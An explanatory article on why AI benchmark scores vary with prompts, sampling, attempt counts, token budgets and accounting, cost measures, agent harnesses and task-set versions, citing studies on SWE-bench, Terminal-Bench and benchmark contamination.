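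Prompts still matter for some current models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and gave it mathematics problems with a prompt from its developer, Z.ai. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), scores on the three mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without it. The five models in CAISI's results table scored within four points of one another on each test, so a loss of that size for one model alone would have put it last.

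No single temperature is neutral for all models. Artificial Analysis uses 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value, and Epoch AI uses each API's default. Both policies let developers influence the temperature. This tests each model fairly, but two models in the same table may run at different temperatures.

### One attempt or several

Most leaderboards report pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. For a task on which each attempt has probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

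1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of success per attempt, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 66%, more than double the single-attempt figure, although the model is no better.

This calculation works for one task, but readers can't apply it to a benchmark total. A model that scores 30% might have a 30% chance of solving each task, in which case its pass@3 would be about 66%. Or it might solve three tasks in ten every time and never solve the others, and then its pass@3 would still be 30%. Most models fall between these two cases, so readers need the results for each task to convert one measure into the other.

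Some tests instead require every attempt to succeed, a measure written as pass^k. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 for its test of data analysis. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each of three independent attempts, its pass^3 is under 3%. The same model could therefore score 66%, 30% or 3% on the same task, depending on whether the test requires at least one success in three attempts (pass@3), success on a single attempt (pass@1) or success on all three (pass^3).

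Pass@k is useful in practice only if there is a way to recognise the successful attempt. A programmer can often run tests on three versions of a fix and keep the one that passes, but a client with three legal memos has no such check. Majority voting doesn't need one, because it submits the most common answer. If two of three attempts must be right, a 30% chance of success per attempt falls to 22% overall, while a 70% chance rises to 78%. Voting can still help below 50% when the wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer then only has to be the most common.

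In *InfoOrgBench*, a majority vote over three runs used three times the tokens and raised GPT-5.6 Terra's average by only 0.5 points. Using the reference answer to pick the best run for each task raised it by 4.5 points. Customers don't have the reference answer, so they would need a perfect judge of the three runs to match that gain.

Some products may follow several lines of reasoning in parallel and merge them into one reply before the user sees anything. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode that performs more model work for each answer and charges for all of it, though its guide doesn't specify whether that work runs in parallel. The mode is separate from the effort setting, so a user can run a model in pro mode at medium effort. A leaderboard would record a pro-mode reply as a single attempt, which is accurate for the product, but the label needs to include the mode because a rival's single attempt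 may have used far less computation.

Models can also retry within a single run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. They told the model whether each answer was right in one version of the experiment, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions, retries added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. Both figures give credit if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In the version without correctness feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last submission.

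They also split a fixed token budget into ten short attempts instead of using it all on one long attempt, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average solve rate rose from 42% to 61% on HLE, but from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, where splitting began to help only when the total budget reached about 23 million tokens. Across all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from the split than older ones, though this is based on only six models. Ten short attempts may therefore make an old model look closer to its successor than one long attempt would.

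### Budgets and lower bounds

Long tasks need large token budgets. In its guide to third-party evaluations, OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent tries to complete an attack that takes many steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. From a starting score of 20%, a relative gain of 59% would give about 32%, while a gain of 59 points would give 79%.

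On either reading, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. An agent that runs out of tokens on a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. If a larger budget would turn some of those failures into successes, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Performance that stops rising as the budget grows is better evidence of a limit, but only for the harness and method used.

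McFadyen and colleagues include runs of five models on The Last Ones, a 32-step AISI range. Three of the models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably had little room to improve because it was already completing a large share of the steps.

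The same researchers ran six models on five other benchmarks with budgets well above the usual range. The table shows the average gain from the top of that range to the largest budget they tried.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest tested | Increase | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
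| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens don't help. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are harder to interpret because their budgets less than doubled, and on Terminal-Bench all six models were still improving noticeably at the cap. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. These gains are also averages, and individual models differed widely, so a larger budget could change the ranking as well as the scores.

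Evaluators sometimes keep a low token cap on purpose. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete reliably. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, but without it, recent models would succeed on so many of the tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

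A shared token cap makes scores comparable at that budget, but not necessarily at others. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. A low cap can therefore hide part of the difference between generations. On four of the six benchmarks, newer models also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve, but this was not true on FrontierMath or HLE. The researchers recommend testing all models over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the score at each point.

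### What counts as a token

Two testers can both set a budget of a million tokens but allow their models very different amounts of work, depending on how they count repeated text. A harness usually sends the whole session back to the model at every step, so the model reads the same text many times. Hosts cache recent text and charge much less for rereading it, but if a tester counts every token equally, rereading can use up most of the budget.

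CAISI uses weighted tokens instead. An output token counts in full. Unique input, which is the text the model reads for the first time, counts at 23%, and total input, including all the rereading, counts at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens, reads 300,000 tokens of new text and has a total input of 10 million:

100,000 + (0.23 × 300,000) + (0.02 × 10,000,000) = 369,000 weighted tokens

CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on two of its harder tests, so this run would fit within either limit. McFadyen and colleagues count all input and output tokens equally, so under their method the same run uses 10.1 million tokens and would exceed the 10-million cap they set for Terminal-Bench.

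CAISI's weights resemble a price list, but they are the same for every model even though prices differ. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, the run costs $2.40 for new input, $3.88 for cached input and $4.00 for output, or $10.28 in total, excluding any fee for storing text in the cache. GPT-6.2 Sol's prices are a quarter of Astra's, so the same 369,000 weighted tokens would cost about $2.57.

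The amount of text in a token depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and the same text now produces roughly 30% more tokens than on its older models. A million-token budget therefore holds about 23% less text for the newer models. The harness also affects the count, and *InfoOrgBench* cautions that its token figures aren't fully comparable across harnesses.

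### Equal tokens, equal money or a whole curve

Testers have three main ways to compare models on equal terms. They can set the same token limit for every model, set the same spending limit, or test each model at many settings and compare the resulting curves. The choice of method can change which model ranks first.

Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has published the average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model on its index. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, it calculates cost by multiplying the tokens a model used by their prices and averaging over the tasks, giving more weight to benchmarks that count for more in the index. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it writes long answers.

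A comparison at equal token use would favour GPT-6 Astra over the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, but one at equal cost would clearly favour Sol. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) put Sol one index point behind Astra, at $0.72 per task against $3.26. Every kind of token cost at least five times as much on Astra, but the average task cost only 4.5 times as much, so Astra must have used fewer tokens, or at least fewer of the expensive ones.

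GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, closed the one-point gap, matching GPT-6 Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task. A customer could run it six times for the price of one Astra run. Where tests can identify a correct answer, those six attempts might solve tasks that Astra would miss in one.

Comparisons between companies also depend on whether models are measured by cost or by tokens. In the same November results, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models on the cost frontier, where no rival beats a model on both score and cost. When Artificial Analysis replaced cost with output tokens, Meta's models dropped off the frontier, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model left on it from outside OpenAI. Meta's place on the cost frontier is partly due to its low prices, which a comparison at equal token counts doesn't take into account.

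Comparing models at equal cost makes sense for a customer choosing between them, and CAISI has compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models by cost. Such comparisons are weaker evidence about the models themselves, because a company can change its prices overnight. For tasks where success can be checked reliably, OpenAI recommends that evaluators also consider the expected cost per success. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time at $4 per attempt needs 20 attempts on average, or $80 per success. One that succeeds 60% of the time at $90 per attempt costs $150 per success. The first agent has a much lower pass rate but is cheaper to use, provided that failed attempts do no harm.

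Plotting score against cost lets evaluators compare models without choosing one budget in advance. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) plotted three OpenAI models at each effort level. For every Terra setting, some Sol or Luna setting scored higher at no extra cost or matched it for less. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of any single pair of scores because it holds across the whole range tested. Often, though, two models' curves cross, so one model is better for small budgets and the other for large ones.

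Score curves take many more runs, and evaluators still have to choose whether to plot scores against tokens or money. The curves also depend on the kind of task. On one group of tasks in *InfoOrgBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about a fifth as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 3.2 points lower. On another group, Sonnet used about a quarter as many tokens and scored 27.1 points lower. Sonnet's token savings seem worth the slightly lower score on the first group, but the larger gap on the second is a good reason to use Sol.

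Costs per task can't be compared across editions of an index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort cost $1.04 per task in July and $1.99 in September. It changed its cost method on July 30, but that raised the estimates only slightly. The tasks probably also became harder. The model scored 59 in July, but its implied score in September was 47, since Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 53, six points ahead of it.

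## The harness and its tools

How much a model achieves with its tokens depends partly on its harness. This software may call the model two hundred times on a single task, and its builders decide what the model reads each time, which tools it can use and when it has to stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) divides the harness into six parts, which handle observation, context, control, action, state and verification. Each part can affect the score.

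### One task, step by step

Suppose a model has to repair a calendar program that shows the wrong weekday after 29 February.

The harness first builds the context, the text the model will read. This text contains standing instructions, the bug report, a list of the available tools and, from the second call on, a record of the work so far. The model also needs a way to find the relevant files, since it can't repair a file it doesn't know about. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that Goose, an open-source coding harness, lists the project's files at the start, while its rival OpenCode leaves the model to look for them. Augment Code, which sells a coding agent called Auggie, builds a searchable index of the whole project. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) describes a password bug that needed a fix in a low-level function, where most agents stopped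 at the higher-level functions they found through ordinary text search.

Next, the harness calls the model, passing on the effort setting and the output limit. Requests sometimes time out when a server is busy, and a harness that doesn't retry them fails the task. *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the independent evaluation organisation METR, describes adding retries to both products. METR also added messages showing the model how much of its token budget it had used.

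The model's reply is only text, so the harness has to extract any tool request from it. To open the calendar's date file, the model might have to write the tool's name and the file's name in JSON, a common data format, and a missing bracket can make it fail the task. The customer-service benchmark tau-bench comes with four harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them ends the attempt after a malformed request, while another lets the model continue. The stricter harness also runs only the first tool when a model requests several at once.

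The harness then runs the request, usually in an isolated copy of the project. Some harnesses offer only a terminal, while others add special tools for searching or editing. More tools aren't always better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the software company Vercel that cutting one agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

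The harness then returns the result to the model. The calendar's tests may print ten thousand lines, and if the harness cuts off the line showing the failing date, the model has to guess. The wording of error messages matters too. In a data-collection task run by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, GPT-4o began all 30 attempts by asking for page 0 of a list that started at page 1. The error message came with a flag that suggested trying again. In 14 attempts, the model eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16, it repeated the same request four to nine times and then submitted an empty file.

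After fifty rounds, the record of the work may no longer fit into the context window, the most text the model can read at once. The harness then summarises the history or drops old parts, which also saves tokens. But if the summary leaves out that the export function uses the same weekday code, the model may fix the display and break the export.

When a fix fails, the harness may send the model the test results, restore an earlier version of the files or start again. Some harnesses do so much at this stage that the choice of model hardly matters. ComtradeBench tests whether agents can collect trade records from an unreliable server. Its standard harness fetched every page, repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the data. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100 in this harness, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8.

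Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then gave those steps to the models. On one task, seven models had submitted identical, fully correct data through the standard harness. Working by themselves, four still got everything right, GPT-4o averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. Llama fetched most of the records in an intermediate version of the test, so its zero doesn't mean that it couldn't collect them. Here it also had to write out every record, and it submitted an empty file.

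Finally, the harness stops when the model signals that the work is finished or reaches a limit. On Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, some models had 250 turns per task and others only 50. The harness must also hand over the result in a form that the scoring program can use. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese model MiniMax M3 scored 93 in OpenCode and 36 in OpenAI's Codex CLI on AgentSkillOS, a test of producing finished files. In Codex, only about a third of its runs ended normally with a usable result, but those runs averaged about 95, so the low score is weak evidence about whether MiniMax M3 could do the work.

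### Scores with tools and without

Search, code execution and file access change what a question tests. A model with search can look up an obscure fact instead of recalling it from training, though it must judge whether the page is reliable. It may also find the benchmark's answers. With code execution, a model can write, run and correct a short program instead of working through a long calculation itself. File access lets a model take notes and work through more material than fits into one prompt.

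Tool-using scores and bare-model scores don't belong in the same ranking. Suppose a model called Heron correctly answers 40 of 100 hard questions as a bare model. Of the 60 it misses, 15 need only a fact that it can look up and 10 need only a calculation that it can program, so tools raise its score to 65. A rival scores 50 as a bare model and 60 with tools, because it knows more facts but searches badly. A table that compared Heron's 65 with the rival's 50 would put Heron 15 points ahead, when it is 5 points ahead with tools and 10 points behind without them.

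No standard correction converts between scores with and without tools. The benefit of tools depends on how many questions need a lookup or a calculation, how well the model uses the tools, and the token budget, since each tool call uses more tokens. Tools can also lower a score, for instance when a model repeats an error from a web page on a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

The label "with tools" covers very different setups. Terminus-2, a plain harness, gives a model only a terminal, which it can use to read files, run programs and write new tools. Claude Code and Codex add their own instructions and tools. To test a model without tools on a benchmark such as SWE-bench, someone would have to choose which files to paste into the prompt, which is part of the task.

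### How far the harness moves coding scores

Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considered the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test, and found the effect especially large for weaker models.

Gaps are even larger on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which uses a 50-task subset of the same benchmark and lists the harness beside the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare its results for SWE-agent, a harness built for coding, with those for HAL's own general-purpose harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the general harness. GPT-5 at medium effort dropped from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini dropped by nearly 48 points.

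Chance can't explain drops this large, but it makes their exact size uncertain. If the two Sonnet scores were independent, the 95% interval for the 34-point gap between them would run from about 16 to 52 points. The models are also from 2025, and HAL tightly limited their reasoning. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for models from companies other than OpenAI. AISI's later tests allowed 16,000 per call.

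In a widely repeated comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. The two figures have very different support. Scale Labs, part of the company that made the benchmark, measured the first and gives a 95% interval of ±3.6 points. The second appears in an April 2026 chart by Quesma (2026), which marks it as self-reported. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took the 55.4% figure from Morph, which sells a search tool for coding agents.

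Results from other tests of Opus 4.5 on the benchmark's 731 public tasks fall between the two. Augment Code ran the model in three products. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, tested it in Terminus-2. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also lists the score Anthropic reported.

| Harness | Opus 4.5 score | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.9% | Scale Labs |
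| Claude Code | 49.8% | Augment Code |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Augment Code |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Anthropic's setup | 51.6% | Anthropic |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Augment Code |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | Self-reported, in Quesma's chart |

With 731 tasks, two independent scores near 50% have to differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In Augment Code's runs, Claude Code and Cursor each scored about 4 points above SWE-agent, which is less than that threshold. Terminus-2, Anthropic's setup and Auggie beat SWE-agent by only just more than the threshold. Augment Code also had an interest in the result, since its own product came first. The evidence supports a harness effect of about 4 to 6 points better than one of 9.5. The two figures for Claude Code are nearly 6 points apart, so a product's name doesn't fully identify a setup.

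CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in both Terminus-2 and Codex. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex. The smaller models gained much more, with GPT-5.4 mini rising from 38.3% to 50.7% and GPT-5.4 nano from 37.4% to 52.1%. Nano in Codex therefore scored about the same as the full GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2. The older GPT-5 gained about 25 points.

These differences are large enough to change which company ranks first. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, 6 points ahead of GPT-5.4. In the companies' own reports, GPT-5.4 led 57.7% to 53.4%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, where both ran in another plain harness called mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.4 led by 7 points. The 6-point and 7-point leads are both larger than chance would usually produce. The harness may not be the only cause of the reversal, because CAIS had also blocked access to parts of the project history that could give away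 the fixes.

Comparable measurements for the newest models are scarce. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) lists a company-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Scale Labs' leaderboard had no entry for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The 9.5-point figure for Opus 4.5 therefore can't be used to estimate how much today's leading models gain from their own products.

### Similar pass rates, different costs

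In July 2026, Vats and Golev published a study that found much smaller gaps. They ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each attempt had a 15-minute limit, and automated tests decided whether it passed.

| Harness | Qwen pass rate | MiniMax pass rate | Qwen tokens per solved task | MiniMax tokens per solved task |
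|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The largest pass-rate gap was 8 points, or four tasks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. Another table in the paper lists one or two fewer solved tasks in four of the six combinations, which would raise this gap to 10 points. Either way, the study is too small to rule out large harness effects. Its results are consistent with a true difference of 15 points for MiniMax, as large as the one Epoch AI found for Kimi K2 Thinking.

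OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This figure includes tokens spent on failures, so it reflects what a customer uses to get one success. But the harnesses count tokens differently. Goose's total for Qwen averages only about 750 tokens per turn. The instructions and tool list, which a model normally rereads every turn, would probably exceed that by themselves, so Goose's count may leave out much of the rereading. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK report their totals in the same way, and the difference between them is only a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

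A more recent test also found similar pass rates and a roughly twofold difference in cost. According to Morph, the Belgian research centre imec ran two newer open-weight models on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks in September 2026, using Claude Code, Codex and the Pi harness. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 tasks in Claude Code, 31 in Codex and 28 in Pi. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32, 33 and 32, but its computing cost was $22.80 in Codex and $45.00 in each of the other two. Because imec measured the cost of computing time, differences in token counting can't have caused this gap.

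Pass rates also don't show how agents fail. In Vats and Golev's study, Goose usually stopped without a solution when it got stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong fix or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The pattern was much the same with both models. A programmer may prefer no fix to a wrong one that looks finished, but both count as zero on a leaderboard.

### When the best harness depends on the model and the task

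The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a far larger experiment in October 2026. Its researchers combined four models with four general-purpose harnesses on six benchmarks, ran every task four times and added some reference systems, for a total of 52,168 runs. All the harnesses had the same tasks, tool permissions and resource limits, but kept their own prompts and methods of managing context. These are the average scores for MiniMax M3.

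| Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (everyday services) | 45.1, Codex | 51.0, DeepAgents | 5.9 |
| ClawMark (office work over several days) | 54.8, DeepAgents | 69.6, OpenCode | 14.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21.6, DeepAgents | 39.6, OpenCode | 18.0 |
| 45 SWE-bench tasks | 30.6, Codex | 62.8, OpenCode | 32.2 |
| AgentSkillOS (producing files) | 36.4, Codex | 93.5, OpenCode | 57.1 |
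| LOCA-Bench (planning with long contexts) | 12.7, Pi | 87.0, Codex | 74.3 |

Changing the harness changed the same model's score by 6 points on one benchmark and by 74 on another. Codex scored lowest on three of the six benchmarks, but on LOCA-Bench it was the best harness for all four models. OpenCode was the best overall choice for MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7, while Codex was slightly better for Qwen3.6.

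The order of the models changed too. On the SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 6 points in Codex, but MiniMax led by 31 points in OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, DeepSeek's lead could be chance, but MiniMax's is far too large for that. So even if the order didn't really change, the choice of harness determines whether the two models look similar or very different.

Some of the gaps remain unexplained. Kimi K2.7 scored 70 on ClawMark in OpenCode but only 12 in Codex and in Pi, although nearly all its runs in those two ended normally. In some replies, Kimi planned an action in its reasoning but then produced neither a tool request nor any visible text. The researchers searched the logs and found such replies in 40.5% of the attempts in Pi, 6.75% in Codex and none in OpenCode. These replies cannot explain most of the 58-point gap, because within Codex and Pi the affected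 attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others.

Results from small tests need even more caution. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in each of tau-bench's four harnesses on the same 15 tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in one harness and 0.400 in another, a difference of four tasks. It tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. The researchers then reran Sonnet in the tool-calling harness without changing anything, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because it passed two tasks it had failed before. That change was half as large as the biggest difference between harnesses, and none of the harness differences they tested was statistically significant. The paper therefore presents these results as estimates rather than as proof that the harness changed the scores.

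### Models trained in their maker's harness

Two models can rank differently in different harnesses, which a test in a single harness would miss. In late 2025, HAL's researchers tested Claude models on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. In HAL's standard harness, CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42%, below the 51% of its predecessor, Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team checked the result and reported it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 78% before any corrections to the grading, while Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower than it had in CORE-Agent.

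The HAL team suggested two possible reasons. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped less capable models, may have held back a more capable one. The results don't settle the matter. Sonnet 4.5 gained 18 points in Claude Code, which fits the first explanation, but the older Sonnet 4 also gained 14.

A company can train a model for a harness by running practice tasks in that harness and adjusting the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The model learns the names of the tools, the expected format for editing a file and what a shortened history looks like. In another harness, it may use the wrong format or wait for feedback that never comes, even if it understands the task. METR notes that Claude Code and Codex have been "explicitly optimized for their respective model families", whereas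 its own harnesses have not. The two products also give the model longer instructions than METR's harnesses do, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

The evidence that models do better in their own maker's harness is mixed. OpenAI's models did better in Codex, OpenAI's harness, than in Terminus-2 in every comparison that CAIS published. Yet Opus 4.5 in Terminus-2 matched the score Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.6 exceeded it by 3 points, so Claude models did well on SWE-bench Pro without Claude Code. In the Shanghai experiment, GPT-5.5 scored 66% on the SWE-bench tasks in Codex, while MiniMax M3 scored 31% in Codex but 63% in OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, however, MiniMax M3 beat GPT-5.5 by 87% to 76% when both ran in Codex.

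The HAL team points out that if training for a particular harness becomes common, companies that make models will have an advantage over independent developers of coding tools. Customers would also find it harder to switch to another company's model, because the new model might do badly in a harness designed around the old one.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which harnesses the researchers compared. HAL compared a specialist coding harness with a general one, so a large gap on coding tasks is unsurprising. Vats and Golev compared three coding harnesses and gave them largely the same instructions, which made the comparison cleaner but removed one of the main differences between real products. The Shanghai researchers kept each harness's own prompts and included tasks well beyond coding that some of the harnesses may have been poorly suited to.

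In a small experiment, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found larger differences between harnesses than between models. They also cite a project that automatically revised a harness for GPT-5.4, raising the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Improving a harness for one benchmark can produce a real gain there, but part of that gain may not carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark.

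Studies also widen the reported spread by giving the largest gap, as in "up to 15 points", which is usually the one that chance has enlarged most. This is a particular problem with small task sets, because one task is worth 2 points in a set of 50 and nearly 7 in a set of 15. Average gaps across all the models and harnesses would be smaller and steadier, but headlines rarely use them.

Models also differ in how much they gain from a harness. In CAIS's results, GPT-5.4's small versions gained about three times as much from Codex as the full model did, which agrees with Epoch AI's observation about weaker models. A capable model can often recover from a confusing error message or find a file that the harness failed to list. But stronger models don't always depend less on their harness. Opus 4.5 was the most capable of the Claude models on CORE-Bench, and it gained the most from Claude Code.

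The Shanghai researchers recommend training models on the same tasks in several harnesses, so that skills such as recovering from errors carry over from one harness to another. But using harnesses reliably wouldn't be enough to make scores equal. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview produced a valid result in 91 to 94% of its runs in each of the four harnesses, averaged over the four benchmarks it was tested on, yet its score on LOCA-Bench ranged from 21% in DeepAgents to 51% in Codex.

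## Task sets, test machines and scoring

Two evaluators can run the same model in the same harness, on a benchmark of the same name, and still give it different tests. They may leave out different tasks, set up the test machines with different amounts of memory, or score the answers by different rules.

The name SWE-bench covers several task sets. Its website lists 2,294 tasks in the original benchmark, 500 in Verified, 300 in Lite (which is cheaper to run), 300 in Multilingual and 480 in Multimodal. Even when a score is labeled "SWE-bench Verified", readers can't tell from the name how many of the 500 tasks the model attempted.

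### Missing tasks and new versions

Some SWE-bench Verified tasks won't run reliably on every evaluator's machines, often because their tests need internet access or incompatible versions of other software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes omitting such tasks as fairly common. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, as it had for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but all 500 for later releases.

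Suppose a model is tested on 477 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and solves 358, or 75%. Its score on the full set would be 71.6% (358 of 500) if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.2% (381 of 500) if it solved them all. The table repeats the calculation for other task counts.

| Version of SWE-bench Verified | Tasks run | Full score if all missing tasks fail | Full score if all missing tasks pass |
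|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 477 | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| CAISI, July 2026 | 489 | 73.4% | 75.6% |

These are the extremes, and the actual effect can be smaller. When Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's official leaderboard score without the 16 tasks it excludes, the score changed from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models had solved at least 11 of the 16 in earlier runs, so the tasks weren't all exceptionally hard. Missing tasks are therefore unlikely to explain a gap of several points, but they could account for a gap of one point.

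A new version of a benchmark can change scores a lot. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, version 2.1 had 89 tasks, while version 4.0 has 66 harder ones with different time and computing limits. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 was worse at technical work. Version 4.1 keeps the 66 tasks and corrects the programs that grade them. Artificial Analysis applied the new grading programs to saved work, so a score could change without anyone running the model again.

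### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove unfair tasks from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives broken tasks and contamination as the reasons.

The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required details the task description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, so a programmer who fixed the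 bug under another function name would still fail. Other tests covered work the description left out. One task describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set, are faulty. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record at the time. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

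OpenAI then tested its own and its competitors' models for contamination. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have learned in advance. All three reproduced some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini recited one description and its fix when given little more than the task's identification number. GPT-5 had been given the correct fixes and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

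The experiment is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points each gained, so evaluators can't subtract the advantage from their scores. Broken tasks make the problem worse because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce its arbitrary function name, which other models would have to guess. Even if evaluators know the share of broken tasks, adjusting every model's total equally would miss this difference.

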